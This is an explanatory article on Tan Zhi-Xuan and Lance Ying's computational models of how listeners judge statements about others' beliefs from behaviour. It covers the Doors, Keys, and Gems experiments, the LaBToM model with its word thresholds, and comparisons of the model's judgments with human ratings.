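# Tan Zhi-Xuan and Lance Ying on interpreting statements about what others believe

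## How can behaviour show whether a statement about someone's beliefs is true?

Epistemic language is language about what someone believes, knows, doubts or considers possible. People mostly use it about others without having asked them, and listeners often can check it only against what the person does. Suppose Alice leaves the house under a clear sky with an umbrella, and a friend says, "Alice believes it might rain." Most listeners would find this plausible, but much less so if she had hung out the washing and left the umbrella by the door. Tan Zhi-Xuan and Lance Ying, working with Lionel Wong, Vikash Mansinghka and Joshua Tenenbaum, have built computational models of how listeners use behaviour to judge such statements, and have compared those models with the judgments of people watching a player solve a puzzle.

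Tan (the surname, though citations usually read "Zhi-Xuan") completed a doctorate at MIT in 2025 under Mansinghka and Tenenbaum. Tan is now a professor of computer science at the National University of Singapore and works on AI alignment and inferring human goals. Ying, whom Tan mentored, was a doctoral student at Harvard and MIT when the work appeared and studies computational models of social cognition.

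### What a belief sentence means, and what counts as evidence for it

In 1962, the logician Jaakko Hintikka gave a precise account of belief sentences in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* gives a version in which "Alice believes that it will rain" is true when it rains in every possible world compatible with what Alice believes. Hintikka later generalised the idea. In a passage that Rendsvig, Symons and Wang (2023) quote in *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, he says that attributing any such attitude to a person means sorting the possible worlds into those that accord with the attitude and those that do not.

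This is an account of what would make the sentence true. It does not help a listener find out whether the sentence is true, because the listener cannot inspect Alice's set of worlds and the umbrella is not part of the definition.

The standard objection to defining belief through behaviour, so that believing it will rain just is being disposed to act as though it will, goes back to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm in 1957. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates it with an umbrella. Someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if they also believe that umbrellas keep the water off and want to stay dry. A person who enjoys getting wet may also expect rain but leave the umbrella at home. So no behaviour corresponds to a single belief, and any definition that lists the relevant behaviour will have to mention other beliefs and desires, which it was supposed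 to avoid.

Functional role semantics still connects beliefs with action but does not try to reduce them to behaviour. On this view, a mental state's content depends on the role the state plays in a person's thinking. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, whose paper is reproduced in part in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, includes roles in perception, in inference and in the practical reasoning that leads to action. Ned Block, in the same collection, draws a comparison with Newtonian mechanics. Students learn terms such as "force" and "mass" together, by solving problems with the theory, rather than from definitions that avoid the rest of it. If "belief" and "desire" work the same way, Chisholm's circle is harmless, but a listener judging a claim about Alice's beliefs has to reason about her aims at the same time.

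Psychologists have a name for the ability to do this. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They thought "theory" the right word because nobody can observe such states directly, and because attributing them yields predictions about what others will do. (Which of Alice's many beliefs a speaker would bother to mention is a separate question, which Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) take up in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*.)

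### Planning in reverse

Tan and Ying's model builds most directly on a study by Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. Participants watched animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots and three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, of which at most two could be there on a given day. In one animation, the student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it, and rounds a building to look at the far spot. The student finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean truck. Participants judged that the student liked Mexican food best and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck was not on campus.

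Baker and colleagues explain the judgment as inverse planning, which means inferring someone's goals and beliefs by asking which of them would make the observed actions a sensible plan. They start with a forward model of a roughly rational agent that sees whatever is in its line of sight, updates its beliefs, and chooses moves that should satisfy its desires without wasted effort. They then consider many combinations of beliefs and desires, calculate how probable the observed walk would be under each, and use Bayes' rule to get a probability for each combination. A model that treats theory of mind as this kind of probabilistic inference is called a Bayesian theory of mind.

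Across 73 scenarios, the model's output correlated with people's average judgments at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When Baker and colleagues replaced the agent with one who always knows where every truck is, the correlation fell to about zero for beliefs and to 0.72 for desires. A cruder model ignored mental states and mapped features of the student's motion onto ratings, using weights that Baker and colleagues fitted to the data. It predicted belief judgments about as well as the full model (0.77) but was worse at predicting desire judgments (0.62).

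Participants in that experiment rated three fixed possibilities: the student expected the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck, or nothing. They did not have to interpret a sentence. Ordinary claims about belief contain "not", "or" and "either", and there are indefinitely many such claims, so a theory of how people judge them needs a way to translate an English sentence into a condition on an agent's mind.

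### A player who knows, an observer who does not

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid puzzle called Doors, Keys, and Gems as its test bed. A player walks through a maze to reach one of four gems, shaped as a triangle, a square, a hexagon and a circle. Locked doors may block the way. A key opens only a door of its own colour, and the player can use each key once. Some keys lie in the open. Others may be inside boxes, each of which is empty or holds one key.

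The observer cannot see inside the boxes, but the player knows what is in all of them from the start. The observer therefore has to work out from the player's movements both which gem the player is after and what the player knows about the boxes.

To represent sentences, Ying and colleagues began with the Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation in which programmers describe objects and their relations so that a computer can plan with them. It can express the claim that a certain key is red or that some key is inside a certain box, and it can combine such claims with "not", "and", "or", "some" and "all". It has no means of talking about minds. They added a single operator, "believes", which takes an agent and any ordinary sentence of the language. "The player believes that there is a blue key in box 1" then becomes:

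`(believes player (exists (?k - key) (and (iscolor ?k blue) (inside ?k box1))))`

A large language model translates the sentence from English after seeing a few worked examples, so the researchers don't have to write a grammar by hand. They don't use the model to judge whether the sentence is true.

That judgment comes from inverse planning. The program lists every combination of a goal and an initial arrangement of keys, and gives each a starting weight. Whenever the player moves, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that move for a player with that goal who knows that arrangement. The probability of a move *a*, given what the player believes (*b*) and wants (*g*), is

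P(*a* | *b*, *g*) = exp(−β Q(*b*, *a*)) / Σ exp(−β Q(*b*, *a′*))

where Q is the estimated cost of reaching the goal by the best available plan after making the move, and the sum runs over all the moves open to the player. The number β sets how strictly the player sticks to efficient routes. At a high β the player almost never wastes a step, and at a low one detours are common. To score the sentence, the program adds up the weights of the combinations in which a blue key really is in box 1 and divides by the total. Because the player knows everything, what is in the box and what the player believes is in the box are the same in each combination.

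In one maze, the player first picks up a red key. The circle is the only gem that requires one, so both the participants and the model inferred that the circle was the goal. Reaching it also takes a blue key. The player then walks past box 1. The participants and the model now rated "the player believes that there is a blue key in box 1" very improbable, since a player who needed a blue key and knew that one was in the box would have stopped for it.

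A made-up example shows how fast the evidence builds. Suppose the blue key must be in box 1 or box 2, β is 1, and the player has just passed box 1 and can either turn back or carry on towards box 2. If the key is in box 1, carrying on makes the best remaining plan two steps longer than turning back would, one step out and one to return, so the formula gives carrying on a probability of about 0.12. If the key is in box 2, turning back is the wasteful move, and carrying on has a probability of about 0.88. An observer who began with even odds would put the chance of box 1 at about 0.12 after seeing the player carry on for one step, and at about 0.02 after a second.

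These inferences depend on the player's goal. A player who wanted a gem that needed no blue key would have walked past box 1 whatever was in it, so the observer would have learned nothing about its contents. The model therefore weighs goals and beliefs together, as it does for the person who likes getting wet. In another maze, the player picks up a blue key, which makes the square and the hexagon likely goals, since both are behind a nearby blue door. The player then walks past that door towards boxes 2 and 3. Both people and the model now thought the circle was a more likely goal. They also thought it more likely that the boxes held a red key and not a blue one, because the circle required a red key.

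### How closely the model matched people

Ying and colleagues built 18 such scenarios, with two or three boxes in each, and wrote two statements about the player's beliefs for each. Some statements were simple, while others used negation or combined several possibilities, for example that there was a blue or red key in either box 2 or box 3. They recruited 100 participants in the United States through Prolific, an online platform, and each participant completed a tutorial and a comprehension quiz before judging nine scenarios. At several points in each animation, participants ticked the gems they thought the player was likely to be after and rated both statements on a scale from 1 ("Definitely False") to 7 ("Definitely True"), where 4 meant equally likely to be true or false. Participants earned a small bonus for correct guesses about the goal, but not for the belief ratings.

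The comparison models each lack something the full model has. The omniscient observer is given the contents of the boxes and marks each statement true or false accordingly. The non-mentalizing observer ignores the player and gives each statement its initial probability. The heuristic mentalizer reasons about goals but assumes the player always moves physically closer to the desired gem, so it doesn't account for subgoals such as fetching a key.

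| Model | Starting assumption | Correlation with human belief ratings (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Each statement equally likely to be true or false | 0.92 (0.91 to 0.93) |
| Full model | All arrangements of keys equally likely | 0.86 (0.85 to 0.87) |
| Omniscient observer | None needed | 0.64 (0.48 to 0.75) |
| Non-mentalizing observer | All arrangements of keys equally likely | 0.19 (−0.03 to 0.40) |
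| Heuristic mentalizer | All arrangements of keys equally likely | 0.19 (−0.03 to 0.40) |
| Heuristic mentalizer | Each statement equally likely to be true or false | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.06) |

The full model also matched people's guesses about the goal, scoring 0.93 compared with 0.17 for the heuristic mentalizer. The version of the full model that starts every statement at even odds fits the belief ratings better than the other version, apparently because participants responded to the evidence for a statement and paid little attention to how likely it was beforehand.

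The heuristic mentalizer fails because it assumes that players simply head for their gem. If they did, the contents of the boxes would not affect where they walk, and their walking would carry no information about the boxes. The heuristic's estimates should therefore hardly move from where they began, which would explain why its score under the second starting assumption is identical to that of the observer who ignores the player altogether. A detour for a key reveals a player's belief, but only to an observer who understands why anyone would make the detour. The omniscient observer's problem is that it has the right answer from the first frame, while people reach an answer gradually and express degrees of confidence on the way.

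Still, these rival models are not very hard to beat. None of them resembles the fitted motion model that had matched the full model on belief judgments in the food-truck study. A rule such as "people who walk towards a box think there is something useful in it", with weights tuned to the data, might have come much closer than 0.19, though the 2024 experiment does not show how much closer. The experiment does show that a model with no fitted motion cues, reasoning only from goals, plans and possible arrangements of keys, can reproduce people's graded ratings of English sentences, including compound ones.

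The assumption that the player knows everything is a more serious problem, and Ying and colleagues name it as a key limitation. In this setting, "the player believes there is a blue key in box 1" is true exactly when there is a blue key in box 1. A participant could therefore give the same ratings by working out what was in the boxes, without considering the player's beliefs. The model also cannot distinguish a player who does not believe that box 1 holds a key from one who believes that it does not. A player who had never looked inside would fit only the first description, and might walk past a box that held the key they needed. The model cannot represent mistaken beliefs or uncertain ones, such as Alice's belief that it might rain, because someone who knew everything would know whether it was going to rain. Ying and colleagues write that to cover these cases, a model would need an observer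 who can be uncertain about another person's uncertainty.

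## How does the model turn an English sentence into a probability?

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, drop the 2024 model's assumption that the player knows what the boxes hold. In their new model, LaBToM (the language-augmented Bayesian theory of mind), the observer must infer what the boxes contain, which gem the player wants, and how likely the player thinks each possible arrangement of keys is. To judge a typical sentence, such as "The player believes there might be a blue key in box 1", the model translates it, infers the player's beliefs, and outputs a number between 0 and 1.

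### A formal language with words like English ones

The earlier notation had one mental operator, "believes". Ying and colleagues replace it with a larger vocabulary that they call an epistemic language of thought (ELoT). The name comes from the hypothesis that people think by combining simple concepts into complex ones, much as they combine words into sentences. ELoT has operators for believing, knowing and being certain, for verbs such as "might" and "must", and for comparisons such as "more likely than".

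Every operator comes down to a single quantity, Pr(A, φ), the probability that an agent A gives to a proposition φ. Following the linguist Daniel Lassiter, the definitions compare this probability with a threshold that belongs to the word. "A believes φ" means that Pr(A, φ) is at least 0.75. Ying and colleagues set the thresholds by fitting them to human ratings:

| Word | Probability the player must give the proposition |
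|---|---|
| could, might | at least 0.20 |
| may | at least 0.30 |
| unlikely | up to 0.40 |
| uncertain | below 0.70 for each alternative |
| likely | at least 0.70 |
| believes | at least 0.75 |
| should | at least 0.80 |
| must, certain | at least 0.95 |

The example sentence contains two of these words, "believes" and "might". If φ stands for "there is a blue key in box 1", its ELoT translation is

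`believes_modal(player, might(φ))`

Here `might(φ)` is a condition that any agent may or may not meet, namely giving φ a probability of at least 0.20. The operator `believes_modal` applies the condition to the player, which leaves

`Pr(player, φ) ≥ 0.20`

This lowered formula only compares a probability with a threshold. It no longer includes the 0.75 threshold for "believes", which is right because someone who says that Alice believes it might rain is reporting that she has a weak belief in rain, not a strong belief about her own probabilities.

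The player knows φ if the player believes φ and φ is true. Variants of this definition cover knowing whether something is true and knowing which box holds a key. "Does not know that" is defined separately, to mean that φ is true and the player doesn't believe it. If it were simply the negation of "knows that", "the player doesn't know that box 1 is empty" would be true whenever box 1 had a key in it, and people don't use the sentence that way. The definition of "knows" is generous, because a player who is 80% sure on a hunch and happens to be right counts as knowing. Many philosophers would require more than luck, but how participants use the word is a question for the experiments.

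Comparisons need no threshold. "More likely to be in box 1 than in box 2" is true if the player gives box 1 a higher probability than box 2, and "most likely to be in box 1" is true if the player gives no other box a higher probability. ELoT also has a version of "most likely" for sentences with nothing to compare, which multiplies the threshold for "likely" by 1.5. With the fitted values, the product is 1.05, which is higher than any probability can be. Unless the code caps the product, a sentence translated this way is false of every player.

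### Getting a language model to write the formula

Ying and colleagues again use a language model to do the translation, guided by worked examples. This time the model is LLaMa 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Such a model can still produce output that isn't a valid formula, for instance by inventing an operator.

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An obvious way to keep the model's formulas valid is to block any token that the grammar of ELoT does not allow next, but this can produce a valid formula with the wrong meaning. For example, if the model starts to write `unsure`, which ELoT lacks, then after `un` the grammar allows only the endings of `uncertain` and `unlikely`. If the model then completes `unlikely`, it cannot go back and change it.

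Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, treat the task as inferring which complete texts the language model would probably have produced, given that the text has to obey the rules. Their program works on several drafts at once. It gives more weight to drafts whose legal continuations have high probability under the language model, and from time to time it drops low-weight drafts and copies high-weight ones. This takes about as much computation as beam search, a standard method that extends a few high-scoring drafts in parallel. LaBToM uses a later version of the technique, from Loula, LeBrun and colleagues' *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025). LaBToM keeps only the draft with the greatest weight, so an ambiguous sentence gets one reading. Ying and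 colleagues point out that the full set of drafts could represent the ambiguity, but leave that for later work.

Ying and colleagues tested the translator on 125 statements with manual translations. With the grammar, 91% of the ELoT translations were equivalent to the manual ones, compared with 69% without it. When the language model had to write lowered formulas instead of ELoT, 42% were equivalent.

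Lowered formulas can express everything that ELoT can, but they are harder to translate into because they are further from English. For example, ELoT has one operator for "knows which" in "The player knows which box the blue key is in." The lowered version has to state that there is a box such that the player assigns a probability of at least 0.75 to the blue key being in it, and the blue key really is in it. The proposition about the key now occurs twice, once inside the probability and once outside. Both are needed, because the formula would not mention the player without the first and would describe a belief that may be false without the second. In the "believes it might be" sentence, the translator would have to take the threshold from one of the two verbs and ignore the other.

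With ELoT, the language model only has to match words to operators, and fixed rules then expand the result into the lowered form without error. A grammar helps little when the model writes the lowered form directly, because a formula with the wrong threshold or half its content missing can still be grammatical. However, the 42% comes from one small model, and a stronger one might manage the expansion unaided.

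### What the player believes, and what the player does

The lowered formula is useless without a value for Pr(player, φ). LaBToM obtains one from a model of how players see and act.

The model represents the player's belief as a set of possible states of the maze, each with a weight. A state is a complete description of the maze, including which key is in which box. The player's probability for a proposition is the total weight of the states in which it is true. If the player opens box 3 and finds nothing, the weight of every state with a key in that box drops to zero. The modelled player never misreads or forgets what it sees.

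To choose a move, the player estimates how far each option would leave it from the goal, and averages the estimate over the states it considers possible:

Q̂(*b*, *a*) = Σ *wᵢ* Q\*(*sᵢ*, *a*)

This is the expected cost of move *a* under belief *b*. Each *sᵢ* is a possible state, *wᵢ* is its weight, and Q\* is the cost of the shortest route to the goal *g* for someone who makes that move and knows that the state is *sᵢ*. The expected cost replaces Q in the Boltzmann rule, the 2024 model's formula for choosing moves, and β has the same role as before.

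An invented example shows how the averaging works. A player needs a blue key, which is in box 1 or box 2, each ten steps away at either end of a corridor. A step the wrong way adds two steps to the journey. If the player thinks the key is in box 1 with probability 2/3, a step towards box 1 has a 1/3 chance of wasting two steps, an average of 0.67, while a step towards box 2 wastes 1.33 on average. With β at 1.1, the player steps towards box 1 with probability 0.68. A player who was certain the key was in box 1 would do so with probability 0.90.

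This way of averaging is known as QMDP. It takes little computation, because each possible state needs only an ordinary search for a shortest path. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, a survey of methods for planning under uncertainty, notes that QMDP ignores partial observability and substitutes a version of the problem in which the agent can see the true state. The agent is uncertain about the state when it chooses its present move but plans as if all uncertainty will be gone by the next one, so it places no value on gathering information.

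Suppose the corridor has a window two steps to the side, through which the player can see into both boxes. A player who thinks each box is equally likely to be the correct one will walk fourteen steps if they look first: two to the window, two back and ten to the correct box. If they just pick a box, they will walk ten steps half the time and thirty the other half, for an average of twenty, so looking first is clearly better. QMDP nevertheless estimates 12 steps if the player first moves towards the window and 11 if they first move towards either box, because it evaluates each possible state separately, and in each one the window is a detour. The two boxes also tie wherever the player stands between them, so a player following QMDP would dither in the corridor, whereas a person would pick a side and stick to it.

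Littman and colleagues observed that in some problems QMDP agents never choose an action purely to learn something, but Hauskrecht, who reports this, adds that it is not true in general. Ying and colleagues describe their player as gathering information relevant to its goal. In Doors, Keys, and Gems it mostly will, because it learns whether a box holds a key by walking up and opening it, which it must also do to fetch the key. Neglecting to investigate would matter more in a setting where people look around before they commit to a plan. If a player went to a window to look out, the observer would mistake the trip for a blunder or infer that the player expected to find something useful beside the window.

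### Running through every possibility

The 2024 program listed combinations of a goal and an arrangement of keys. LaBToM's program adds a third element, the player's initial belief. Probability can be spread over a set of arrangements in infinitely many ways, so Ying and colleagues allow only the beliefs made by dividing three equal particles among the arrangements, each representing a third of the player's confidence. Three possible arrangements allow ten such beliefs. With four gems to choose from, that makes 4 × 3 × 10 = 120 combinations. Eight arrangements allow 120 beliefs and 3,840 combinations. The experiment's mazes needed between 120 and several thousand combinations.

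Those numbers are small enough for the program to work through every combination instead of sampling. It reweights each one after every move as before, but now also removes from the player's belief any possibilities the player would have seen to be false. When the observer also sees what is in an opened box, the program discards the combinations in which that box holds something else.

Each combination includes a complete history of the player's beliefs, so the program can assess statements about the past as well as the present. In one of the paper's examples, a player walks away from box 1 and looks in box 3, which is empty. The statement that the player *thought* the blue key must be in box 3 becomes more probable as the player walks there, and it stays so afterwards because finding the box empty doesn't change what the player had expected. The statement that the player *believes* a blue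 key is more likely to be in box 1 than in box 2 becomes less probable at first, but recovers strongly when the player leaves box 3 and walks past box 2 to box 1.

### From probability to rating

The last step is to score the sentence. As before, the weights of the combinations in which the lowered formula is true add up to the probability of the sentence. Ying and colleagues do not use that probability as their prediction of what people will say. Instead they start every statement at even odds, as in the better-fitting version of the 2024 model. The result is the normalized likelihood. For a statement *S*,

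normalized likelihood = P(moves | *S*) / (P(moves | *S*) + P(moves | not *S*))

A score of 0.5 means that the moves are no evidence either way.

The corridor example shows the difference this makes. These numbers are also invented, but they are close to what the Boltzmann rule gives with β = 1.1. The goal is known, the four possible beliefs start out equally likely, and the observer sees the player take one step towards box 1.

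| Player's probability for box 1 | Weight before the step | Probability of the step | Weight after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 2/3 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

"The player believes the key is in box 1" is true only if the player assigns that location a probability of at least 0.75, which happens only in the first row. After the step, the statement has a probability of 0.45. The normalized likelihood compares how probable the step is if the statement is true with how probable it is if the statement is false. These probabilities are 0.9 and 0.37, the average of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The normalized likelihood is therefore 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.37), or 0.71.

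"The player thinks the key might be in box 1" is true in the first three rows and has a probability of 0.95 after the step. The step has an average probability of 0.63 in those rows and 0.1 in the last row, which gives a normalized likelihood of 0.86.

The two statements are 0.50 apart in probability and 0.15 apart in evidence. Much of the probability gap existed before the player moved, because "might" is easier to satisfy and started at 0.75, whereas "believes" started at 0.25. The step raised "believes" from 0.25 to 0.45, which is good evidence for it, though it is still less likely than not. An observer who reports the probability would mark the statement as doubtful, while one who reports the evidence would say it looks fairly plausible.

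Normalized likelihood is awkward to treat as a probability because a statement can score higher than one it implies. A player who believes that the key is in box 1 must also think that it might be there, so "believes" can never be more probable than "might". But suppose the player ignores box 2, a step away, and sets off on a long walk to box 1, and that a player certain of box 1 would do this with a probability of 0.9 and any other player with a probability of 0.1. "Believes" then scores 0.90 and "might" 0.79. This could well be right as a prediction about ratings, since the long walk is strong evidence of conviction, which "might" understates. A system that needed to know how likely the statements were would have to use the ordinary probability.

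### What the thresholds do in practice

A well-known objection to defining belief by a probability threshold is that someone can then believe two statements without believing their conjunction. Suppose a player gives a probability of 0.8 to there being a red key in box 1 and 0.8 to there being a blue key in box 2, and the two are independent. The player believes each statement, because 0.8 is above the threshold of 0.75, but does not believe that both are true, because the probability of that is only 0.64. Yet most listeners who accepted the two separate reports would accept "the player believes there is a red key in box 1 and a blue key in box 2" without further evidence. On Hintikka's account they would be right to, because if each proposition holds in every world compatible with the player's beliefs, so does their conjunction.

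Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem unless it is raised to 1, because the probability that every proposition in a long enough list of independent propositions is true will fall below any lower threshold. Defenders of thresholds reply that people sometimes do believe each proposition in a list without believing that all of them are true. A writer can believe every sentence in a book and still expect the book to contain a mistake. This is a good reply for a book of a thousand sentences, but it is less convincing when only two keys are involved.

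The problem cannot arise for the initial beliefs in Ying and colleagues' experiment. This follows from their published definitions and settings, though they don't report it. With three equal particles, a player's initial probability for any claim about the boxes is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The threshold for "likely" is 0.70, so only a probability of 1 satisfies it. The same is true of "believes", "should", "certain" and "must", so all five words apply in exactly the same cases. "Could", "might" and "may" also coincide, since 1/3 is enough for each. A player therefore believes a claim if it is true in every state the player considers possible, and thinks it might be true if it is true in at least one. This matches Hintikka's definition, which is why the conjunction causes no trouble.

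Discarding particles as the player looks into boxes doesn't separate the words either, because two remaining particles give probabilities of 0, 1/2 or 1, and one gives 0 or 1. The differences among the thresholds of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.95 therefore have no effect on a statement that applies one of these words to a claim about the boxes, and ratings of such statements cannot show that "must" is stronger than "likely". It matters only whether a threshold is above or below 2/3, but that makes a large difference. In the corridor, "the player thinks the key is likely to be in box 1" scores 0.71, the same as "believes". If the threshold for "likely" had been 0.65, a player who gave box 1 a probability of 2/3 would have met it, and the score would have been 0.80.

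Ying and colleagues chose a set of beliefs rich enough for comparisons such as "more likely in box 1 than in box 2", and three particles suffice for that. More particles would let the model distinguish between the words, but would require much more computation. With eight possible states, ten particles would allow 19,448 initial beliefs instead of 120, and the program would have to follow more than 600,000 combinations through the maze.

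## How well does the model match human judgments, and where does it fail?

The researchers wrote the test sentences for the 2024 experiment themselves. Ying and colleagues also tested LaBToM on sentences written by participants. One group described what a player seemed to believe, and other participants judged those descriptions.

### Collecting the sentences and the ratings

The study used 20 Doors, Keys, and Gems scenarios, each with two or three boxes containing up to two coloured keys in total. This time the player did not know everything. In some scenarios they acted as if they had no idea where the keys were, and in others as if they were confident but wrong.

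Forty-two people in the United States wrote the sentences. Each watched ten animations, which stopped before the player reached a gem and before all the relevant keys had been revealed. They then wrote at least two sentences about the player's current beliefs about what was in the boxes, and at least two about the player's initial beliefs. Ying and colleagues dropped eight writers who had not followed the instructions and about a third of the remaining sentences. That left 241 statements about current beliefs and 228 about initial ones, for a total of 469, although one table caption in the paper gives 464.

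The 2024 model could not represent many of these sentences. Modal verbs such as "might" or "must" appear in 112 of them, and 56 use an expression of probability, as in "The player is unsure what color the key in box 2 will be." There are 37 that say the player knows or does not know something, and 118 that make compound claims, for example with "or" or "if". A sentence can belong to several of these groups, and at least 146 belong to none.

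New participants rated the sentences, with 94 people judging current beliefs and 104 judging initial beliefs. Each watched ten of the scenarios, pausing at several points to tick the gems the player might be after and to rate two sentences from 1 to 7. The researchers excluded seven people from the first group and five from the second because their guesses about the gems were unusually poor.

Each scenario had five sentences about current beliefs and five about initial beliefs, and each participant saw two of each five at random. Three of the five were plausible sentences, which the researchers chose to be as varied as possible. The other two were implausible sentences that participants had written about different scenarios. Each average rating came from about 17 people for current beliefs and 20 for initial ones. Including implausible sentences makes the test somewhat easier, since a model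 gets credit just for identifying them as a poor fit. The ablations, versions of LaBToM with one component removed, had the same advantage.

### What each ablation loses

The table gives the correlation between each model's scores and the average human ratings. LaBToM's scores are normalized likelihoods, which measure how well a sentence explains the player's moves compared with its negation.

| Model | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
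|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Non-planning ablation | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| True-belief ablation | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When Ying and colleagues replaced the automatic translations with their own, LaBToM's overall correlation rose to 0.81. Mistranslated sentences therefore explain only a small part of the gap between the model and people.

The non-planning ablation assumes, like the heuristic mentalizer of 2024, that the player just tries to move closer to the gem. It still tracks what the player sees. If the player opens box 3 and finds nothing, the ablation correctly infers that the player no longer believes there is a key in it, which is enough for a moderate correlation on current beliefs. Initial beliefs are harder to infer because the player has not yet looked in any box. The only evidence of what they expected to find is their route, which is uninformative if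 the model assumes players never go out of their way for a key.

The true-belief ablation can plan, but it assumes that the player knows from the start where all the keys are. It is the full model from 2024, which reached 0.92 in an experiment where that assumption was correct. Here its judgments are often the opposite of people's. Suppose the player opens box 2 and finds it empty. Most people would now accept that the player had thought there was a key in it. The ablation rules this out, because a player who knew where all the keys were would have known that the box was empty. It also fails on claims that the player is unsure.

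The 0.92 and the 0.76 are not comparable because the sentences and the players were different. But the drop from 0.92 to 0.10 for essentially the same model shows how much the earlier result depended on the player having nothing to learn.

### A player who changes course

One scenario shows how the ratings change as evidence comes in. The player needs a red key, which could be in one of three boxes, and starts by walking upwards, away from box 3. Participants and LaBToM both then give scores above 0.5 to the statements that the player believes, and believed at the start, that box 3 is empty. They give a lower score to "The player believes that box 3 may contain a red key," because someone who thought the key might be there would have been more likely to look.

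The player then opens box 2, finds it empty, and heads back down towards box 3. Participants and the model both assign a lower probability to the player believing that box 3 is empty. They also lower the probability that the player believed this at the start, but by less. Ying and colleagues explain that the return trip leaves two possibilities open. The player may have been sure that box 3 was empty and reconsidered after finding box 2 empty, or may only have thought that box 3 was less promising than box 2.

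By going back to box 3, the player passes up box 1, so participants and LaBToM both give a high rating to the statement that the player thinks the red key is more likely to be in box 3 than in box 1. To get this right, a model has to represent how the player ranks unopened boxes. It also has to keep the player's uncertainty separate from the observer's, because an observer can be fairly sure that someone else is unsure. In another scenario, for example, both people and LaBToM give a high rating to a claim that the player is uncertain.

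### Does a sentence fit its own scenario best?

Participants rated only some of the 469 sentences. To use all of them, Ying and colleagues scored each sentence in the scenario it was written for and in one or two others, where the player took a different route through the same maze. A good model should usually score the sentence higher in its original scenario.

| Model | Beliefs | Average score in own scenario | Average score in others | Sentences scoring higher in own scenario |
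|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | Current | 0.78 | 0.48 | 71% |
| LaBToM | Initial | 0.73 | 0.51 | 70% |
| Non-planning | Current | 0.70 | 0.54 | 65% |
| Non-planning | Initial | 0.70 | 0.70 | 39% |
| True-belief | Current | 0.35 | 0.35 | 11% |
| True-belief | Initial | 0.51 | 0.50 | 16% |

A tie counts as a failure here, so a model that guessed would not necessarily get 50%. The true-belief ablation got 11%, probably because it gave most sentences the same score in every scenario, not because it systematically preferred the wrong one. Many of LaBToM's errors were also ties or near-ties, because many of the sentences it got "wrong" were plausible in both scenarios. For example, two players who take different routes could easily both be unsure where the red key is.

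For current beliefs, the non-planning ablation comes within six percentage points of LaBToM, and each percentage has a standard error of about three points. The two models differ more clearly in how much their average scores fall outside a sentence's own scenario, by 0.30 for LaBToM and 0.16 for the ablation. For initial beliefs, LaBToM does far better than the ablation. As with the ratings, planning matters most when the observer must infer what the player expected before opening anything.

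### Were the results fitted in advance?

LaBToM has ten probability thresholds, for words such as "believes" and "might", and a parameter β that sets how strictly the player sticks to efficient moves. Ying and colleagues chose the values that gave the highest correlation with the ratings, then reported the correlation with those same ratings. A model with eleven adjustable numbers can fit chance patterns in the data, so the reported correlation of 0.76 may overstate how well LaBToM would match new ratings.

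To see how much the thresholds mattered, Ying and colleagues also searched for the values that made the fit worst. Even with those values, the correlation was 0.71, far higher than for either ablation. So most of LaBToM's advantage comes from how it infers beliefs and combines words, not from carefully chosen thresholds.

The model represents beliefs coarsely, with three particles, so each threshold has in effect only three settings for simple claims about initial beliefs. This leaves little room for overfitting. It also means that the good fit is not evidence for the particular threshold values, so the study doesn't show that people use "believes" for probabilities above 0.75.

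The test on all 469 sentences is somewhat more reassuring, since only 125 of them were in the set selected for rating and the others had no influence on the thresholds. But they come from the same 20 scenarios, so the test doesn't show much about how the model would do in unfamiliar ones.

Ying and colleagues also checked the assumption that people treat every statement as equally likely to be true or false before they see any evidence. With hand-translated sentences, the version of LaBToM built on this assumption had a correlation of 0.81 with human judgments. A version that instead gave equal weight to each possible situation, which made some statements more probable than others at the start, had a correlation of 0.78.

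In 2024, the same comparison gave 0.92 against 0.86, and Ying and colleagues suggested that people are willing to say someone believes something only if there is evidence for it. The new result points the same way, but a difference of 0.03 is weak support. For most of these sentences, the strength of the evidence and the probability of the claim must rise and fall together.

### Where people and the model disagree

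Ying and colleagues describe four ways in which the ratings differ from LaBToM's. First, people avoid the ends of the scale. Averaging would partly produce this, since a sentence can only average the top score if every rater gives it. It also has little effect on the correlation, which would stay the same if participants moved all their ratings halfway towards the middle. Anyone predicting the ratings themselves would have to correct for it.

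People also seem to adjust how they interpret words like "likely" to the context. Suppose a player gives box 1 a probability of 0.5. If there are two boxes, few people would say that the player thinks the key is likely to be in box 1. If there are five boxes and the other four share the remaining 0.5, the description sounds much better. LaBToM uses the same threshold for "likely" in both cases. Ying and colleagues suggest that a better model would include pragmatic reasoning, or reasoning about why a speaker chose one word over another.

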